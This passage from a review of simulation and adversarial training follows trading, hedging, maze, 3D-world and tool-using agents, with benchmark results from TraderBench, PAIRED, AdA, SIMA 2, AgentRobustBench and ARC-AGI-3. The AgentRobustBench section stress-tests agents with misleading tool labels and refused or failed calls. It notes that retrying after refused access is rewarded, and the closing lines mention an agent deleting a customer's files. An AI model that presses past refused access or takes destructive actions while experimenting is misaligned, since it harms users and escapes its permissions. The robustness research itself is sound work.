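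The test did not include a sudden crash. The paper's summary credits the method with better results in extreme events like the COVID pandemic, but the crash of March 2020 falls in the validation years. The volatile period in the test is 2022, when interest rates rose and supply chains were under strain. In the paper's example, a fund that tracks industrial metals, ordinary reinforcement learning made large gains in 2022 and then lost money in the calmer market. The trader trained against an adversary without a generator avoided heavy losses but earned the least of the three trained models. The full method made money in both phases and returned 26 per cent a year on a fund whose price barely changed overall.

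That is evidence that the trader can cope with a gradual change of regime. It is weaker evidence that the adversary was the reason, because the researchers do not show whether its altered economies resembled 2022. They could check this by comparing the adversary's indicators with the actual ones from that year. The generator also does not model the effect of the trader's own orders on prices. One trade a day in a large fund would hardly move the price, but the same method could mislead a big investor or anyone who trades in a thin market.

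### Adversarial training for hedging

Hedging asks less of a model than trading does. Suppose a bank sells a customer an option to buy a share at 100 next month, and the share will end at either 110 or 90. At 110 the bank owes the customer 10, and at 90 it owes nothing. If it holds half a share, it gains 5 on the share in the first case and loses 5 in the second, so it is down 5 either way. It can charge 5 for the option and carry no risk. Real prices move many times before the option expires, and the bank has to keep adjusting its holding:

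profit = price charged + Σₜ δₜ (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − amount owed to the customer − trading costs

In deep hedging, a neural network trains on simulated share price paths and chooses how many shares to hold at each step.

*Adversarial Deep Hedging* (Hirano, Minami and Imajo, 2023) trains a hedging model on price paths generated by an adversary. The generator is trained only to make the hedger's results worse, not to imitate past prices, and the two networks learn in alternation. Larger price swings always hurt the hedger, so the generator's swings grew far beyond realistic levels. The hedger still learned something useful, because the best hedge for some contracts doesn't depend on the size of the swings. Suppose a bank has sold an option to buy a share at its current price of 100. If the share can end at 120 or 80, a bank holding half a share is down 10 either way, before counting what it was paid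 for the option. With smaller swings it would lose less, but half a share would still be the right holding. Hirano and colleagues warn that this does not hold for every contract. The best hedge for a barrier option, for example, does depend on the size of the swings.

The researchers tested the hedger on 20-day stretches of the S&P 500 since 2000, the same index from 1931 to 1950, and the Brazilian index since 2000, using ten combinations of option and risk measure on each. The adversarial hedger had a lower cost than those trained on Brownian motion and the Heston model in 6 of the 30 cases, 5 of them in the 1931 to 1950 data, but most differences were small. So training against an unrestricted adversary worked about as well as training on simple formulas. It still relied partly on a formula, because they picked the best version of each hedger by its score on Brownian motion.

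*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) uses an adversary that alters ordinary simulated paths. The typical change across all the paths must stay below a limit, so the adversary can make larger changes to the few paths where they do the most damage. On paths from the Heston model, an adversary with a small limit raised an ordinary hedger's loss by 27 per cent, though the researchers describe the resulting change in the paths' statistics as minor.

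They then trained hedgers on such altered paths. With only 5,000 simulated paths, adversarial training cut the average loss from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000, both kinds of training gave an average loss of about 1.95. Much of the benefit of adversarial training in simulation is therefore protection against having too little data, which is a different problem from a change of regime.

Their test on real prices is the best evidence on how the hedgers perform in a crash. They fitted simulators to data up to 8 March 2020 and tested the hedgers on the prices of five large American companies from 9 March, when the S&P 500 fell by more than 7 per cent. One simulator kept its settings fixed at values estimated from the previous 250 days. The other used domain randomisation, drawing its settings at random from the range of estimates since September 2008. The table shows the average result over the five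 companies, with share prices scaled to start at 10.

| Simulator settings | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at recent values | −2.19 | −0.40 |
| Drawn from the range since 2008 | −0.43 | −0.37 |

Random settings and the adversary each removed about four-fifths of the loss, and using both did little better than using one. For Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway, adding the adversary to random settings made the result slightly worse. The random settings also drew on estimates that began in the autumn of 2008, so the training range already included the effects of one major crash when another occurred. The results cover only five companies, with one price path each, all in the same crash, so they amount to little more than one trial.

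It makes sense that this approach worked better for hedging in a crash than it might for trading. The contract fixes what the bank owes at every share price, and a crash does not change that. For a hedger, much of a crash is a covariate shift towards more volatile price paths, which simulation can generate. But a trader depends on the relation between today's signals and tomorrow's return, which a new regime can reverse.

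### Crises that a model can recognise but not predict

Simulation could also change how often a model meets a crisis in training. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, examines what that would achieve. The preprint, by an independent researcher, treats a market as switching between a calm state and a crisis state. If each state always behaves in the same way, a model's error changes between training and use by exactly

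(crisis share in use − crisis share in training) × (error in crises − error in calm)

Suppose a model that predicts whether an index will rise tomorrow is wrong on 46 per cent of calm days and 52 per cent of crisis days. If crises made up 20 per cent of the days in its training data but make up 60 per cent of the days when it is used, its overall error rate rises from 47.2 to 49.6 per cent. A developer could remove this gap by adding simulated crises to the training data until the shares match, but would need to know in advance how common crises will be.

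Poudel tested this on ten share indices from America, Europe and Asia between 2000 and 2025. In each of 84 windows, five kinds of model trained on eight years of data and predicted the next two. A statistical method labelled each day calm or crisis from its returns and volatility, and a classifier could tell the two apart with about 96 per cent accuracy. The predicted penalty tracked the change in error well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, when the calculation used the true share of crisis days in the following two years. The correlation fell to 0.08, and the margin of error included zero, when the calculation used only information from the training years.

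Both parts of this result are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The classifier's inputs were past returns and volatility, nearly the same quantities used to define a crisis, so its accuracy was close to guaranteed. The correlation of 0.73 is partly built in, because the predicted penalty and the measured gap both include the difference between the two crisis shares. The ten indices also go through the same crises at about the same time, so there are far fewer than 84 independent tests.

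The failed forecast was also crude. It used the chance of moving from calm to crisis on the next day as a stand-in for the share of crisis days over the next two years, which is a different quantity. If calm spells last 200 days on average and crises 50, the chance of a crisis beginning on a given calm day is 0.5 per cent, while crises take up 20 per cent of all days. A less crude forecast might do better, although decades of effort by investors suggest that making one would not be easy.

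The theoretical part of the paper is stronger. Poudel proves that if the training data contain no crisis, a model's extra error in the worst case is at least the probability of a crisis multiplied by a measure of how much crises differ from calm markets, however many calm days the data include. A simulator can add crises to the data, but the developer still has to decide how many, and too many will make the model needlessly cautious in calm markets. Worst-case training doesn't require estimating how likely a crisis is, but it may prepare the model for conditions that never occur. Neither approach covers a crisis that behaves unlike the simulated ones, since the formula assumes that all crises are alike.

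### Language models that barely react to manipulation

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as traders, without training them on synthetic markets. It altered real cryptocurrency prices in three ways. One version added occasional bursts of trading volume and random noise in prices. Another added false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range and then falls back. The third added misleading signals for popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average of prices crosses a long-term one. Each score out of 100 combines total return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and the largest loss.

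| Models | Unaltered prices | Noise | False breakouts | Planted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, average | 33.1 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, average | 47.0 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

In the abstract, 8 of 13 models have nearly constant scores, but the results cover only 12 models, 7 of which have nearly constant scores. The thirteenth model appears to be a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons at length before answering. Reasoning at length raised Qwen3-32B's score for finding financial facts by 26 points and its cryptocurrency score by 0.3 points.

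Yuan and colleagues infer that the constant models followed one fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying and holding. The scores fit this inference, but they do not report the trades. Such a model is like the robot that never moves and so has no sim-to-real gap. A ranking based only on how far scores fall under attack would place these models among the most robust. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, came second overall on the benchmark.

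The models that did trade show little sign of being fooled. Three of them scored slightly higher with planted signals than without, and GPT-4o improved by a wider margin. Only Gemma 3 27B's score collapsed, and that happened under random noise. It largely recovered when the signals were deliberately misleading. Each model had one run on six trading tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The manipulations were also fixed in advance, whereas the Go attackers won because they trained against one particular program. A comparable test would train a manipulator against each language model. *TraderBench* tests whether a model copes with disturbed prices, which is closer to domain randomisation than to facing an opponent.

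### Invented histories and live markets

Practitioners object that even a thousand synthetic histories are versions of the same past. *Fake data can help backtesters up to a point* notes that a picture of a cat will always look like a cat, while "a picture of a market is always changing." One quant quoted there also worries that the generator may learn too simple a version of the market from the data, which could do more harm than good.

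The objection is right about generators fitted to prices alone, for the reasons given earlier. The usual reply is that several versions of history are still better than one. A strategy may have survived 2008 because of the order in which good and bad weeks fell, and invented histories can expose that luck. Regulators already test banks on scenarios that have not happened, such as the severe recessions used in the American stress tests. A stress test needs a plausible scenario but no estimate of how likely it is, so a generator can help find weaknesses even when its probabilities are wrong. Training requires a more accurate generator, because a trading model will learn to profit from any mistakes the generator makes.

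The case for synthetic markets would be stronger if models trained in them had made money in real ones. The traders and hedgers described above were tested on past prices, which cannot react to their orders. Other systems have been tested live. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* compares general language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in live currency markets, but it does not test training on synthetic prices. A firm with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret, so published work may understate what is possible.

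Live tests are slow, too. Yuan and colleagues note that one existing benchmark needs 50 days of live trading for each round. Even that is far too short to separate skill from luck. A good strategy, with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, needs about four years before its average return is two standard errors above zero, and the market may well have changed regime by then.

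## Agents trained across generated worlds and unreliable tools

The adversary that altered economic indicators for the trading model combined simulation with adversarial training, because it chose the model's simulated training conditions. Its designers had to cap the size of its changes, because an unlimited adversary can make the task impossible, as an unlimited push on a robot can. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed PAIRED, a method that removes the need for a hand-set limit, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

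### An adversary that needs the task to be possible

An engineer using PAIRED supplies an environment with some settings left open. In the main experiment, an agent had to find a goal on a small grid, and the open settings were the positions of the goal, the obstacles and the agent's starting point.

PAIRED trains three networks together. The designer places the items on the grid one at a time. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then each make several attempts to reach the goal. The protagonist is the agent that the engineer wants to use afterwards, and the antagonist is there to show that the task can be done. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret:

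regret ≈ antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

The designer and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the protagonist trains to lower it. Suppose an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.01 for each step it takes, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0.

| Grid | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps, both agents succeed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
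| 20 steps, only the antagonist succeeds | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 60 steps, only the antagonist succeeds | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The designer gains nothing from an impossible grid or from one that both agents solve. It gains most from the easiest grid that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns that grid, its regret falls to zero and the designer has to build a harder one. A plain worst-case opponent would get the same reward from the grid with the walled-off goal as from either grid that only the antagonist solves.

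In effect, PAIRED approximates

minimise over θ: max_ξ∈Ξ [ best possible score in ξ − score of θ in ξ ]

The quantity in brackets is the shortfall in Chen and colleagues' theory, where limiting the largest shortfall gave a better guarantee than limiting the average. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches a point where neither the protagonist nor the team of designer and antagonist can improve, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that networks trained against each other do not always reach such a point.

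The braking car shows why regret can be a better target than the worst outcome. Suppose the simulator includes an icy road where the obstacle first comes into view 10 metres ahead. Even a perfect driver would hit it at about 19.5 metres per second. Every braking rule has its worst outcome on that road, so a designer who compares only worst outcomes learns almost nothing about which rule is better elsewhere. Regret there is close to zero because no rule could do much better, so training to reduce regret focuses on roads where braking earlier would have helped.

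### Mazes the agents had never seen

Dennis and colleagues trained agents on PAIRED's grids, random grids or grids from a worst-case opponent, then tested them on layouts drawn by a person. Each agent had a memory and saw only the small area in front of it. The researchers trained five networks with each method and gave each network ten attempts at each layout.

All three methods did well on grids that simply had an unusual number of obstacles, although the worst-case agents were weaker when there were 50. The differences were larger on difficult layouts. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, against 10 per cent for the worst-case agents and none for those trained on random grids. In Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded 18 per cent of the time and the others never did.

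PAIRED's agents still failed most of the time, and 50 attempts by five networks is a small sample. When they succeeded, it was probably because they had practiced in similar surroundings. PAIRED's designer had built long corridors, which random placement almost never produces, and the researchers point out that an agent in a corridor sees much the same thing as an agent in a maze. As with the robots, the test combined familiar parts in a new arrangement.

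The researchers also tested a simulated hopping robot like the one in Pinto and colleagues' experiments, with an adversary that twisted its joints. They raised the adversary's strength over the first 300 rounds of training, from a tenth of the robot's strength to its full strength. The worst-case adversary then made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero. PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible, and its robot coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction. Training against a worst-case adversary with a well-chosen strength limit might have worked better, but finding that limit takes tuning that PAIRED avoids.

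PAIRED also depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail a solvable task, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible task, so the designer gets no reward for building it. KataGo's ring weakness was similar, since neither copy of the program could exploit it. More recent work has tried to improve the estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that calculating exact regret requires the best possible policy, which is unavailable in complex environments, and favours tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that the usual estimates miss difficult levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They propose a new estimate and give the designer more frequent feedback,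 because a single score for a finished level does not show which of its many pieces made it hard.

### Worlds with hidden rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds where some or all of the rules could be hidden, so it often had to discover them by experiment. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two came close together. Combining worlds, goals and rules gave more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

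AdA had one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each training task. The world returned to its starting state after every trial, but the agent kept its memory. It could use an early trial to find out which objects combine and a later one to collect them efficiently. Its parameters did not change during a test, so all the learning happened in its memory, as with the cube-solving hand.

A program, rather than a trained designer, chose AdA's training tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It sampled tasks at random, estimated the agent's regret on each and kept those with the highest regret in an archive, replacing the lowest-scoring task whenever a new one scored higher. AdA trained only on this archive. Compared with training on tasks drawn uniformly at random (plain domain randomisation), this greatly improved both the agent's first attempts and its later ones. Along with the trading experiment,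 it is one of the few direct comparisons in which choosing hard conditions beat choosing random ones. The researchers trained one network per variant, having seen little difference between runs.

On more than 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks from the generator used in its training, the agent AdA did better when it had more trials. On 30 hand-written tasks, its median score rose with practice at least as steeply as that of human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

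The hand-written tasks tested new combinations of the kinds of objects and rules used in training. AdA failed a small set of tasks that people could solve, including one in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in training. Even 25 billion tasks don't cover every situation, because they all come from one set of building blocks.

### Worlds made from video

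Another source of environments is a model that has learned from video, like the one Waymo uses to simulate roads. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the first version of Google DeepMind's Genie does this. One network compresses each frame of a video into a short code, z. Another infers an action, *a*, that accounts for the change from one frame to the next. A third learns to predict the next frame's code:

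zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

The system works out the actions itself, so it can learn from ordinary internet videos that don't record button presses. A user or an agent can then choose an action, and the model generates what happens next. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) traces the progress from the 2D platform games of the first Genie to the 3D scenes of Genie 2. It also describes DIAMOND, a model of Atari games used as a training environment for game-playing agents.

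Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description in real time and keeps it consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Its developers claim in a NeurIPS abstract, also titled *Genie 3*, that agents can now train in an "unlimited curriculum" of environments.

The best evidence for this claim is an experiment in *SIMA 2*, by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025). The SIMA 2 agent is a version of the language model Gemini that sees a game's screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of human players, then practised in a set of training games. Gemini Pro without this training completed only 7.0 per cent of the tasks in those games, so general knowledge from the internet was not enough.

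The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had never played. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas SIMA 1, an earlier agent not built on Gemini, did so in only two. People new to the game succeeded in about 19 per cent of their first attempts at a selection of the tasks, but the team cautions against comparing them directly with SIMA 2. Minecraft was also not entirely new to SIMA 2, since Gemini has probably learned from many of the online guides to the game.

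SIMA 2 then improved by practising on tasks that Gemini invented. One copy of Gemini proposed a task that the agent could probably do, and another watched a video of the attempt and scored it out of 100. The agent then trained on these scored attempts. In a survival game called ASKA, which was also new to it, SIMA 2 at first reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it passed all of them. The team measured this improvement on the tasks the agent had practised, so it shows adaptation to one game.

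A separate experiment used Genie 3 to test transfer. The team had SIMA 2 practise in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, then tested it in natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the unseen ones. The team calls this a preliminary example. Genie 3 generated both the practice and the test scenes, Gemini scored the attempts, and most tasks involved only finding the way to something. The team did not test whether equal extra practice in ordinary games would have helped as much, and the experiment does not measure the sim-to-real gap.

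Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, initially for a small number of testers. It uses Gemini models to help keep scenes coherent. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, although DeepMind had claimed a few minutes for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists training agents such as SIMA as a possible future application. It also says that objects drift over time and that interactions among several agents are still hard to model. Both limits matter where simulation is most needed, as with the Waymo cars whose batteries ran flat after hours stuck in traffic among many other drivers.

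A model trained on video, like any generator fitted to records, can also reverse cause and effect. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another survey, lists poor physical consistency among the main limitations of video models for games.

### Typos, duplicate tools and failed calls

Most language-model agents work in software rather than in 3D scenes. They act by writing the name and inputs of a tool, which is another program such as a calendar or a search service. In the usual tests, users spell correctly, each tool has a clear description and every call gets an answer. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between these conditions and real use as a sim-to-real gap and apply domain randomisation, as roboticists do.

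One study applied 22 types of change to 199 tasks from five existing tests, producing 3,522 harder versions. Each type corresponds to a fault that software developers have reported or to a published study. In one reported fault, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze.

| What varies | Examples | Counterpart for a robot | Typical fall in accuracy across 21 models |
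|---|---|---|---|
| Text | spelling mistakes, reworded requests and descriptions | sensor noise | under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | a second tool with the same name, a similar but wrong tool | clutter | 10 to 20 points |
| Labels that guide the choice | a wrong tool whose name ends in "Fast" or "Budget" | – | about 40 points |
| Response to the first call | time-out, refused access, garbled reply | friction and motor errors | about 30 points |

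Larger models did not always cope better with failed tool calls. The 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 lost 38 points when its first call failed, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 29.

To test training as a remedy, the researchers started with ToolRL, an existing recipe that uses reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to call tools. It rewards the model for choosing the right tool and inputs on 4,000 examples. They kept the recipe but replaced the clean examples with altered ones, drawn evenly from the 16 types that involve text, tools or labels. They left out failed calls to test whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar problem. The models in the table all have 3 billion parameters. The last four columns are calculated from the reported falls in accuracy.

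| Model | Unaltered tasks | Altered text | Extra tools | Misleading labels | First call fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Taught to copy correct calls, clean examples | 59.8% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

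Training on altered examples did not reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. It helped most with misleading labels and failed calls. It made no difference to performance when extra tools were present, although training had included such cases. A version trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered examples did about as well overall.

The gain on failed calls is the most interesting result, because the training examples included none. Zhou and colleagues report that the altered examples closed 27 per cent of the gap between unaltered tasks and tasks with a failed call. The baseline for that figure is the model trained on clean examples, whose accuracy after a failed call had fallen from the original model's 37 per cent to 32 per cent. Accuracy with altered examples was 41 per cent, only about 4 points above the original model. Training a model to copy correct calls was far more damaging.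 Its examples also included no failed calls, and it almost never recovered from one, much like the driving imitators whose training examples rarely showed a car recovering from a mistake.

The researchers think the altered examples made the model more persistent. After a failed call, the model trained on clean examples gave up without retrying in 380 of the 1,194 tests, compared with about 240 for the one trained on altered examples. Some of the extra attempts succeeded, and others called the wrong tool. However, the scoring favours persistence. Each test contained exactly one failure, and a model earned full marks for retrying the right tool, even when the error was a refusal of access. In real use, a service that refuses access will usually refuse again, so it may be better to ask the user.

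A second test of transfer gave a clearer result. The researchers trained a model only on altered text and extra tools, then tested it on misleading labels. Its accuracy was 23.0 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent after clean training and 30.3 per cent after training of the same size that also included misleading labels. Training on the other problems alone therefore produced just over a third of the gain from training that included misleading labels.

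The trained model got 46 per cent of the altered tasks right, while a tool-calling model almost five times its size got 47 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 50 per cent, and an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53 per cent without this training. The researchers tested their recipe only on a small model and on tasks that need a single correct call. They also drew the alterations at random from a fixed list, as *TraderBench* did with its manipulated prices. A designer like PAIRED's could instead search for tool descriptions that one agent handles and another gets wrong.

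### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a small game-like world without instructions and tests whether it can find out what its actions do and what the goal is. It is an interactive successor to the ARC puzzles that Lehman and colleagues discussed. People can solve all the environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

The April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by a leading model at the test's release in March was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation uses this score for comparison with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9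 per cent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is strong evidence that these systems are not helpless in unfamiliar environments, but it does not show why they improved. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on thousands of simulated games, as DeepMind did with AdA. The models may also have become better at reasoning during the task, by guessing the rules and testing the guess. Neither company has published how much of the gain came from each.

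The two Astra scores came from the same model on the same day, so extra training cannot explain the 37-point difference between them. Changing how the software managed the model's working memory was enough to produce it. This agrees with the experiments on AdA, in which networks with better memory adapted much more successfully. Simulated training may still have contributed by teaching Astra to use its memory so well.

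The SIMA Team compared Gemini with and without game training, and a similar comparison would be useful for ARC-AGI-3. A developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practised in simulated games, then run both with the same harness. If the copy without practice scored nearly as well, broad historical data and reasoning would be enough to handle this kind of novelty. If it scored close to zero, the case for simulation would be much stronger.

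Even then, the result would apply to settings where an agent can experiment without doing much harm. A wrong move in a game wastes a few steps, and AdA's world returned to its starting state after every trial. But an agent that learns what a tool does by calling it may delete a customer's files.
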